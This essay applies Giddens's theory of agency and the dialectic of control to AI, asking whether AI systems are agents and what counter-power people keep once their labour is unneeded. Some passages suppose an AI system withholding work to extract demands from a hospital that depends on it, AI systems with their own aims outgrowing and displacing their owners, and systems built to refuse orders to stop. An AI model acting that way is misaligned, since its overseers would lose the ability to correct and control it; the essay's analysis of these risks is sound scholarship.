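Giddens's theory seems to rule out a firm or state that carries on after people stop taking part, because it holds that structure exists only in social practices and in "memory traces orienting the conduct of knowledgeable human agents."

Defining structure as something that requires human beings protects people less than it appears to. Suppose that a company's last employee leaves, and its AI systems go on trading, signing contracts and suing other companies in courts that AI also runs. By this definition, the company no longer has any structure, but it could still buy the land under a village and have robots clear it, forcing the villagers to move.

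Alternatively, Giddens may have written "human" because people were the only relevant agents he knew. He calls it a truism that a society would end if all the agents involved in it disappeared, but he does not say these agents must be human. On this reading, an institution could outlast human participation if AI systems were agents and knew how to carry on its practices.

People might also keep taking part in institutions in ways that hardly matter. A shareholder might approve the accounts once a year with a click, and a judge might sign rulings that an AI system drafted and that she has no time to read. Human conduct would still sustain the company and the court, as Giddens's theory requires. But if the company can find another shareholder and the court another judge, neither person has much bargaining power. The theory can therefore be right that institutions consist of human conduct, even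 if that conduct gives no one power over them.

### Would an AI system be an agent?

In 1985 Giddens wrote that "not all agents are human beings," but he gave no example. The year before, he had written that the knowledgeability found in nature "in the form of coded programmes" is far removed from the cognitive skills of human agents. He was comparing social life with things in nature that reproduce themselves and did not mention software, although the remark sounds like a judgment on computers. To find out what his theory implies about AI, one has to apply his tests of agency.

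AI systems easily meet the requirement to make a difference. The ones that broke into other organizations' computers during tests in 2026 changed the course of events. But floods do that too, and they aren't agents, so an agent has to do more than make a difference.

An agent must also be able to act otherwise. Many AI models pick their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently each time, but a die can also land differently. Giddens contrasts action with reactions like blinking, so a system that changes what it does when given a reason is better evidence of agency. For example, it might refuse to draft an eviction notice until somebody shows it a court order. A skeptic can reply that the system's programming and the messages it receives determine everything it does. But one could say something similar about a person's brain and upbringing, and Giddens calls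 people agents without first settling whether their choices have causes.

The third test is whether a system monitors its own conduct. Human agents keep track of what they are doing and of their situation, and they expect others to do the same. *Negotiating Agency and Control* (Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2021) found that some machines do this in a limited way. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, constantly checks its surroundings and adjusts its route. The paper also examined whether machines are knowledgeable in Giddens's sense. The American retailer Target had a system that inferred from purchases of products like body lotion that a customer was pregnant, sometimes before her family knew. Gibbs and colleagues concluded that such systems have practical consciousness, Giddens's term for knowing how to carry on with an activity without necessarily being able to put it into words. They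 thought machines still lacked discursive consciousness, the ability to explain one's reasons.

That was in 2021, and language models can now explain at length what they are doing and why. Giddens says that people judge one another's competence in daily life mainly by whether they can explain most of what they do if asked. A model's explanation may not match the process that produced its behavior, but Giddens noted that, similarly, the reasons people offer can differ from those that guided them. He thought this mattered less than how much of their knowledge people never put into words.

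His standard for knowing a rule was also fairly low. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, one person writes down a series of numbers that begins 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another works out the formula, n² + n − 1. For Giddens, understanding the formula is being able to apply it correctly and continue the series, not something that goes on in the mind alongside the calculation. An AI system that writes 41 next has met this standard, and so, probably, has one that handles an unfamiliar insurance claim as an experienced clerk would.

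The body is a greater obstacle. The 1979 definition that Little quotes in *Giddens on agents and structures* limits action to "corporeal beings." In 1984 Giddens still held that one cannot discuss action apart from the body and the coherence of an acting self. A robot has a body, and a model in a data center at least has hardware. But the same model may be holding ten thousand conversations at once, and its owner can copy, alter or delete it. It is hard to say whether this is one agent, ten thousand, or none. This matters in practice because a worker who strikes for a raise expects to still be there to receive it.

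Some current AI systems plausibly count as agents if agency means responding to reasons, monitoring one's conduct and following rules, but most of them do not if it requires a body and a lasting self. Giddens had no reason to choose between these standards, because human beings meet both.

### When the owners depend on their machines

Gibbs and colleagues have already extended the dialectic of control to machines. They argue that people and intelligent machines negotiate control with each other, and that software that manages workers adds a new kind of control to the struggle between employer and employee. Uber's software assigns rides, tracks drivers, and can automatically dismiss those whose ratings fall too low. It also occasionally prompts drivers to take a selfie to confirm who is at the wheel. If the software cannot tell whether the selfie matches the driver's profile picture, it sends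 both to a person who has about thirty seconds to decide.

Gibbs and colleagues are too hopeful when they take this hidden work as a sign that people will keep control over the tasks at which software falls short. The person comparing the pictures is easy to replace, and each decision may help train the software that will eventually make the work unnecessary. The software is also probably not the drivers' superior. Uber wants the drivers' compliance and uses the software to get it, much as a factory owner uses a time clock. But Gibbs and colleagues rightly point out that people can withhold honest information. They mention people who deliberately feed AI systems misleading inputs, for example to make a system mistake a turtle for a rifle.

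If AI systems are agents, however, Giddens's argument also works in their favor. A hospital that handed its scans, prescriptions and operating schedule to an AI system and dismissed the staff who did this work would depend on the system as completely as Hegel's master depended on his slave. If the system could refuse to work until the hospital met some demand, it would have counter-power for the same reasons the staff once did. Giddens's confidence in the resourcefulness of the oppressed is therefore less encouraging when applied to such a system than to prison inmates.

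Being an agent would give the system little counter-power if the hospital could easily replace it. The hospital might restore an earlier version, which a mill owner could not do with a striking weaver, or rent a competitor's system the same day. But if every available system refused for the same reason, and no radiologists were left to read the scans, the hospital would have to give in or close. An owner who wants to avoid this has reason to keep some human staff, who would then gain a little counter-power.

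The system would also need aims of its own, because bargaining requires intention, even though agency in Giddens's sense does not. A hospital loses money when a scanner stops working, but a technician can repair the scanner without negotiating with it. A system without aims could not bargain even if the hospital depended on it completely.

At some point the AI system might become the superior, since nothing in Giddens's argument favors human beings over other agents. If the hospital cannot do without the system, but the system can get electricity and repairs elsewhere, then the system is the more autonomous of the two, even if the hospital owns it. People would still have counter-power over the system as long as it needed them to run the power stations, fix the servers or give it permission to operate. Once other machines did all of this, people would lose that counter-power because they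 would have nothing the system needed.

### Does somebody have to gain what people lose?

Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, contrasts the zero-sum view of power, on which people can lose power only if someone else gains it, with the variable-sum view, on which everyone can gain or lose power together. The zero-sum view is intuitive and very old. Read interprets Machiavelli as believing that the Senate and the people of Rome could both gain power only by conquering someone else.

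Giddens rejects the zero-sum view because power in his broad sense is part of all action, not only of contests. Prison officers and inmates can therefore both gain from an effort-bargain, and power has no intrinsic connection with sectional interests, he says. But he was also dissatisfied with the best-known alternative, Talcott Parsons's view that power is mainly something a society has and uses for common purposes. In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), Giddens argued that Parsons was at least as one-sided as the theorists he criticized, because he set aside most of what they had written about coercion. Read thinks Giddens never quite delivered a replacement.

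A small example shows how this affects the argument about AI. Suppose we measure a party's capacity by the number of houses it could decide to build in a year. In one town, the few owners of building firms can together build 20 houses a year, and everyone else can together build 80. Then AI raises the total from 100 to 360. The table gives three ways this could happen, assuming that everyone within a group gains or loses in the same proportion.

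| | Owners | Everyone else | Systems that no person directs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| The owners command the AI | 320 | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| No person commands the AI | 10 | 40 | 310 | 360 |
| No person commands the AI, but people use it too | 30 | 120 | 210 | 360 |

If the owners command the AI, people still hold all the capacity, although the owners have 89 percent of it. If no person commands the AI, the total grows just as much, but people can build only 50 houses instead of 100. The capacity to build the other 310 might belong to firms that nobody controls or to AI systems with aims of their own. No person has gained, so people's loss of 50 houses does not fit the assumption that power is zero-sum among people.

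Everyone except the owners can build 40 houses in both cases, so by this measure they are no worse off under machines than under the owners. But the owners would understand a petition asking them to share what they have, and they could decide tomorrow to do so. It is much less certain that a collection of unsteered firms or AI systems could do the same.

In the last row, people's share of the total capacity falls to 42 percent, but everyone can build more houses than before. A falling share is therefore not a loss in itself. Anyone who claims that AI disempowers people has to show either that people can do less than before or that other agents will use their larger share against them.

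That could happen if land ran short. Suppose the town has only 200 empty plots. The systems that no person directs can build 210 houses a year, so if they start first they can fill every plot, and people who are able to build 150 houses will build none. As Read notes, the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued similarly that two states can grow richer together, but that the one growing richer faster gains in their rivalry. Giddens's broad definition of power covers the ability to build houses, but that ability is of little use to people who can't get a plot. They would need some influence over whoever assigns the land.

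## Counter-power that does not rest on being needed

People who can't get a plot might still influence whoever assigns the land, even if nobody needs their labor. They might own some of the land, vote for the town council or be able to block the road to the building site. Anyone who expects AI to end people's counter-power has to show that resources like these would not be enough. Most of them work only if somebody complies, such as a judge who upholds a title deed, so replacing those people with machines could affect these resources too.

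### Owning the machines

If the dismissed stitchers owned the shoe factory, they would have little reason to mind that it no longer needed them. Some people expect humanity as a whole to live off the AI it owns, as landlords live off rents. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that this would last. He compares humanity with the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries.

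According to Millidge, the aristocrats owned the wrong kind of capital. Factories and railroads earned more than land, and most of the growth went to new firms, which outsiders found it hard to invest in. An index fund has a similar problem today, because it buys established companies and misses most startups. Landowners also couldn't charge newcomers the full value of the land they rented out. They knew what a field of wheat would yield and set the rent accordingly, but an industrialist knew better than they did what a mill on that field would earn, and kept the difference. Millidge thinks independent AI systems could accumulate their own capital in the same way.

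Small losses of ownership compound. Suppose the economy doubles each period, and newcomers end each period with a tenth of what the original owners would otherwise have had. After ten periods, the original owners hold only 35 percent of the economy, but they are 357 times as rich as when they started. Millidge accepts both results. He expects people to lose control of the economy while living much better than they do now, over several decades or even centuries.

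However, humanity would lose its share only if the newcomers were AI systems. In the Industrial Revolution they were other people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing. The law does not currently let AI systems own property in their own name, and Millidge wants to prevent AI systems that can trade, copy themselves and support themselves financially. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where his essay was also posted, added that humanity's loss might be small if AI systems faithfully served their owners. It would be as if aristocrats with half the capital also had half of all industrialists and workers working to make them richer.

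Other commenters disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another asked what had become of the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Those families lost their property when they lost power, no matter how well they had invested it.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect the largest fortunes to grow instead of being diluted. Today new entrepreneurs regularly overtake the heirs of earlier ones, but Trammell and Patel think this will stop once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. The rich would save more than others and could invest in private companies closed to small savers. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines replaced labor, or to their heirs. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist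 Brian Albrecht responded by asking which assumptions this conclusion needs. It involves separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

On either view, most people would have little economic power. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. People without capital usually get it by saving part of their wages, which they could no longer do. Many poorer families own a house, but Trammell and Patel doubt that a cheap house in Kansas City would be worth much in an economy of robot factories.

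Shareholders also need managers to obey them. Managers know far more about a company than an investor who owns small stakes in it and five hundred others. Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow. But an AI manager might also be more obedient than a human one, which would give owners more control. Owners would still need courts and police, or machines that replaced them, to enforce their claims.

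A public fund avoids the problem that most people own so little. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norwegians cannot sell their part of it, and they can influence how the state uses it only by voting. An essay that Scott Alexander quotes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the best case for a world with AI as a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway. Everyone would live well, but people without much capital would have no chance of affecting anything beyond their own social circle.

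### Votes and rights

A vote gives people power only if officials count it and losing candidates leave office. In January 2021 Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger followed the law and refused, so the voters' choice stood. If AI systems ran elections and guarded government buildings, the result would depend on whose orders those systems followed.

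Being needed for their labor hasn't reliably protected people's right to vote either. Planters in Louisiana depended on Black farm workers, but the state adopted a new constitution in 1898 to keep Black people from voting. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. The Fifteenth Amendment was supposed to prevent this, but the federal government did not enforce it.

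Black Louisianans lost the vote while others needed their work. Their work therefore can't be all that secures the vote, and people might also keep it after their work loses its value. But the written right did little for Black Louisianans when nobody with enough power was willing to enforce it.

Trammell and Patel think that democracies could redistribute wealth more easily once machines did all the work. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of what they earn to get them to work hard, and voters tend to think that the rich deserve inherited wealth less than wages. But investors can move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, he puts all new investment into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of his capital as the other after about a decade. If robots that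 build robots earn 100 percent, this will take less than a year. Voters in one country might therefore fully control their government and still be unable to tax the owners of AI. They would need other governments to cooperate, and a government that attracted much of the world's capital might prefer not to.

### Threats and scarce inputs

People can also have power because they can do damage. Trammell and Patel write that real power may consist in "being sufficient for destruction" as well as in being necessary for production. AI may let more people cause great harm, for instance by designing a virus. Trammell and Patel hope that societies can find a way to leave people enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to people starting to go to the gym when work no longer kept them fit.

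Armed groups in the Niger Delta exercised effective counter-power by disrupting oil production, even though nobody needed their labor. Nigeria's oil industry took over land and polluted rivers there but employed few local people. From 2006 the groups blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, which cut the country's oil output by as much as a third. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty and paid more than 20,000 former fighters around $400 a month. Most of the payments went to former fighters, and other villagers still had polluted rivers.

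Sabotage has the advantage of requiring nobody else's compliance, but cheap drones could guard a pipeline that soldiers cannot. Threatening to release a virus would be much worse for bargaining than threatening to break a pipeline, because the virus could kill the people who made the threat. If a million people could each release one, they would find it hard to promise safety in return for concessions, since none of them could guarantee what the others would do. Their government would have a strong reason to watch them all or lock them up.

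Control over something that AI needs is less dangerous to use. A data center requires land, electricity and chips. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex the site of a large data center that would have used the city's water. Residents' opposition led the developer to redesign the data center to use less water, but the developer pressed ahead on the same site, outside the city limits.

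Land also differs from labor in that someone can take it from its owner without making it less useful. A company that needs a farmer's field needs the farmer only to sign the deed of sale. If a court orders him to sell or robots take his land, he loses his leverage, whereas an employer who drives away a skilled stitcher loses her skill too. Resource owners as a group may not get very rich either. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 percent, and think it could stay low for a long time.

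Chips offer more leverage because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. All of them rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines from Chinese buyers since 2019. This dependence gives power to ASML, its engineers and the Dutch and American governments, but someone in Lagos or Kansas City gets none of it unless one of those governments has to listen to them. That power will last only until someone else learns to build the machines.

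### Power and luck

People with no capital, no vote and nothing to threaten anyone with could still live well if their superiors cared about them. The political theorist Brian Barry would have called such people lucky. As Lukes and Haglund explain in *Power and Luck* (2005), Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, even against opposition, and luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier, but that does not make it more powerful.

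The retired shoe workers whose former employer pays them a pension out of kindness are lucky in this sense. Whether they also have power depends on what they could do if he decided to stop paying. They have some power if they could sue him and win, but none if they could only hope he changes his mind.

Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, argued that luck can be systematic. Some groups regularly get what they want without acting, because of their position in society. His main example is capitalists, whose interests governments serve partly to avoid hurting the economy. Lukes and Haglund object that calling this luck ends the search for its causes. Something must sustain an advantage that a group keeps over time, even if a single win can be luck. Capitalists have had less power in Scandinavia than elsewhere because of political choices.

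Their objection is good, and it also applies to kindness. If the factory owner has paid the pension for thirty years, he may have done so because he promised to, because his neighbors would despise him if he stopped, or because he still knows the workers by name.

One reply is that being well treated matters more than having power. Millidge thinks a minor rich person today is probably better off than a powerful lord several hundred years ago, and a commenter on his essay argued that humanity's peaceful loss of control might not be bad at all. Most people would surely rather be healthy pensioners without influence than serfs with the power to ruin a harvest. Many people with influence also find exercising it tiring and would be glad to do less of it.

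The reply is strong if the good treatment is secure. Another commenter doubted that the powerful would stay kind to people who could never fight back, and cited veganism as a comparison. Many people feel sorry for farm animals but still eat them. The comparison is not decisive, since people often treat powerless humans far better than they treat chickens, and someone who controls AI might have a family and a conscience. Obedient machines would carry out a kind ruler's wishes as reliably as a cruel one's, but they would leave subordinates unable to do anything about it if a kind ruler's successor were cruel.

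### Why states look after pensioners

Rich countries spend about 8 percent of national income on public pensions, which suggests that people can be treated well for decades after employers stop needing them. Whether this is a good sign for a world without work depends on why states pay these pensions.

One explanation is that pensioners vote. In 2024 Britain's new Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million of them. The cut was very unpopular, and after heavy losses in local elections in May 2025 the government restored the payment to most of those who had lost it. Pensioners had effective counter-power in that case, but votes can't be the whole explanation, because dictatorships pay pensions too. In *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared countries with similar economies and populations and found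 that democracies did not spend more on pensions than other governments and, if anything, spent slightly less.

Dictatorships may have had other reasons for paying pensions, including a need for the people who were still working. Bismarck introduced old-age pensions in Germany in 1889 largely to make workers loyal to the state. A worker of thirty who expects a pension has something to lose in a revolution. Workers also benefit from their parents' pensions, because they might otherwise have to support their parents themselves. Pensioners therefore have allies whose labor is needed, but they would lose these allies if nobody worked.

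Family affection would not disappear with wages, but it has limits. In *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005), the economist Edward Miguel studied killings in a poor rural district of Tanzania, where the victims were mostly elderly women whose own relatives accused them of witchcraft. These killings were about twice as common in years of drought or flood, when families were short of food. If AI made everyone richer, relatives would have less reason to see an old woman as a burden. But families can share only what they have, so affection would not help a family in which nobody had an income.

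Pensioners often say that they have earned their pensions, and this widespread feeling makes pensions hard to cut. But past contributions do not always create a legal right to a pension. Ephram Nestor had paid Social Security taxes for nineteen years when the United States deported him in 1956 because he had been a Communist in the 1930s. The government stopped his pension, and in 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that his contributions had not given him a property right to it. Past work might protect the last generation that had jobs, but not their grandchildren, who would have no past work on which to base a claim.

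Finally, people may think it wrong to let the old go hungry. Such moral norms best explain why many states also support people who have been severely disabled since birth, most of whom have never had a job and some of whom cannot vote. These norms do not depend on anybody's labor, but Nazi Germany shows how far a government can depart from them. In 1940 and 1941 it gassed about 70,000 patients from asylums and nursing homes, whom doctors selected partly by whether they could work. In August 1941 the bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, condemned the killings in a sermon and warned that nobody would be safe in old age if the state could kill unproductive people. Hitler stopped the gassings that month, though hospital staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Historians disagree about how much the sermon contributed, but the regime did not want to anger Catholics whose sons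 were fighting in its war.

Of these explanations, votes and moral norms would have the best chance of surviving if nobody's labor were needed, but both would lose the support they now get from workers. We can't tell from the evidence on pensioners whether votes and norms would be strong enough without it, since every state that has protected pensioners has also needed the labor of most of their children.

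### Fixing the terms early

If votes and shares might outlast the need for people's labor, people have reason to secure them while they can still strike. Irwin and colleagues similarly argue that governments should pass a tax on AI before losing all incentive to do so.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Under a 10 percent tax, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. It would pay the customer's country, so a country without data centers or AI companies of its own could collect revenue too. Companies might underreport their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud providers that run the models to check the count. If that fails, the company would pay a standard rate based on average use of that type of model.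 As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. The cloud providers' checks and the standard rates still need technical research, and a firm that ran its own model on its own computers might escape all three measures.

To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to AI sold to final consumers, not to businesses. Someone who paid a chatbot to plan her vacation would be taxed, but the automated shoe factory would pay nothing on the system that replaced its planners. If people spent $5 billion a year on AI for themselves and firms spent $95 billion, a 10 percent tax would raise $500 million, instead of the $10 billion it would raise if it covered both. Revenue would also fall as people lost their incomes and bought less. Irwin and colleagues deliberately leave aside the more extreme case in which AI consumes most resources as well as producing them, but that is when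 people would need the money most.

Irwin and colleagues hope to protect government budgets and living standards, but they do not reserve the tax revenue for any particular purpose, so a government could spend it on pensions or on police drones. They also suggest phasing the tax in only when AI companies' profits become enormous, to avoid slowing innovation. This conflicts with the argument for acting early. A tax that is not yet collected has no beneficiaries to defend it, and by the time the profits arrive, the government may no longer need its citizens.

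Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote because these men would not have believed a promise of higher spending, which the elites could have broken as soon as the threat of revolution had passed. The vote gave the poor a say in later decisions. By the same reasoning, workers who are still needed should ask for votes, shares and board seats rather than promised payments. But votes, shares and board seats can be taken away too, as Louisiana showed.

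A constitution can make that harder. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians may not spend the fund's principal, but since 1982 almost every resident has received a yearly dividend from its earnings. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividends. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protected the fund but not the payments. The fund survived, but Alaskans lost about half of that year's dividend, even though two generations had come to rely on it and all the adults among them could vote.

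*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes similarly protecting institutions that deal with long-term dangers by requiring a supermajority to change their budgets. Sahoo's simulations suggest that such measures would preserve people's ability to overrule AI for longer than ordinary oversight would, but the simulations assume the rates at which institutions lose their skills. The budgets would also be protected only as long as somebody enforced the constitution.

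AI itself might enforce payments to citizens. Trammell and Patel note that committing an AI system to a policy may be easier than committing a person. A government could build its tax-collecting systems to pay every citizen a share and refuse orders to stop. People would then receive the money even if nobody needed them and no official cared about them. Whoever could retrain the systems could still end the payments, so the government would have to give up that ability or divide it among people who distrusted one another. If it gave up the ability completely, nobody could correct a mistake or raise a once-generous payment that no longer covered the rent.
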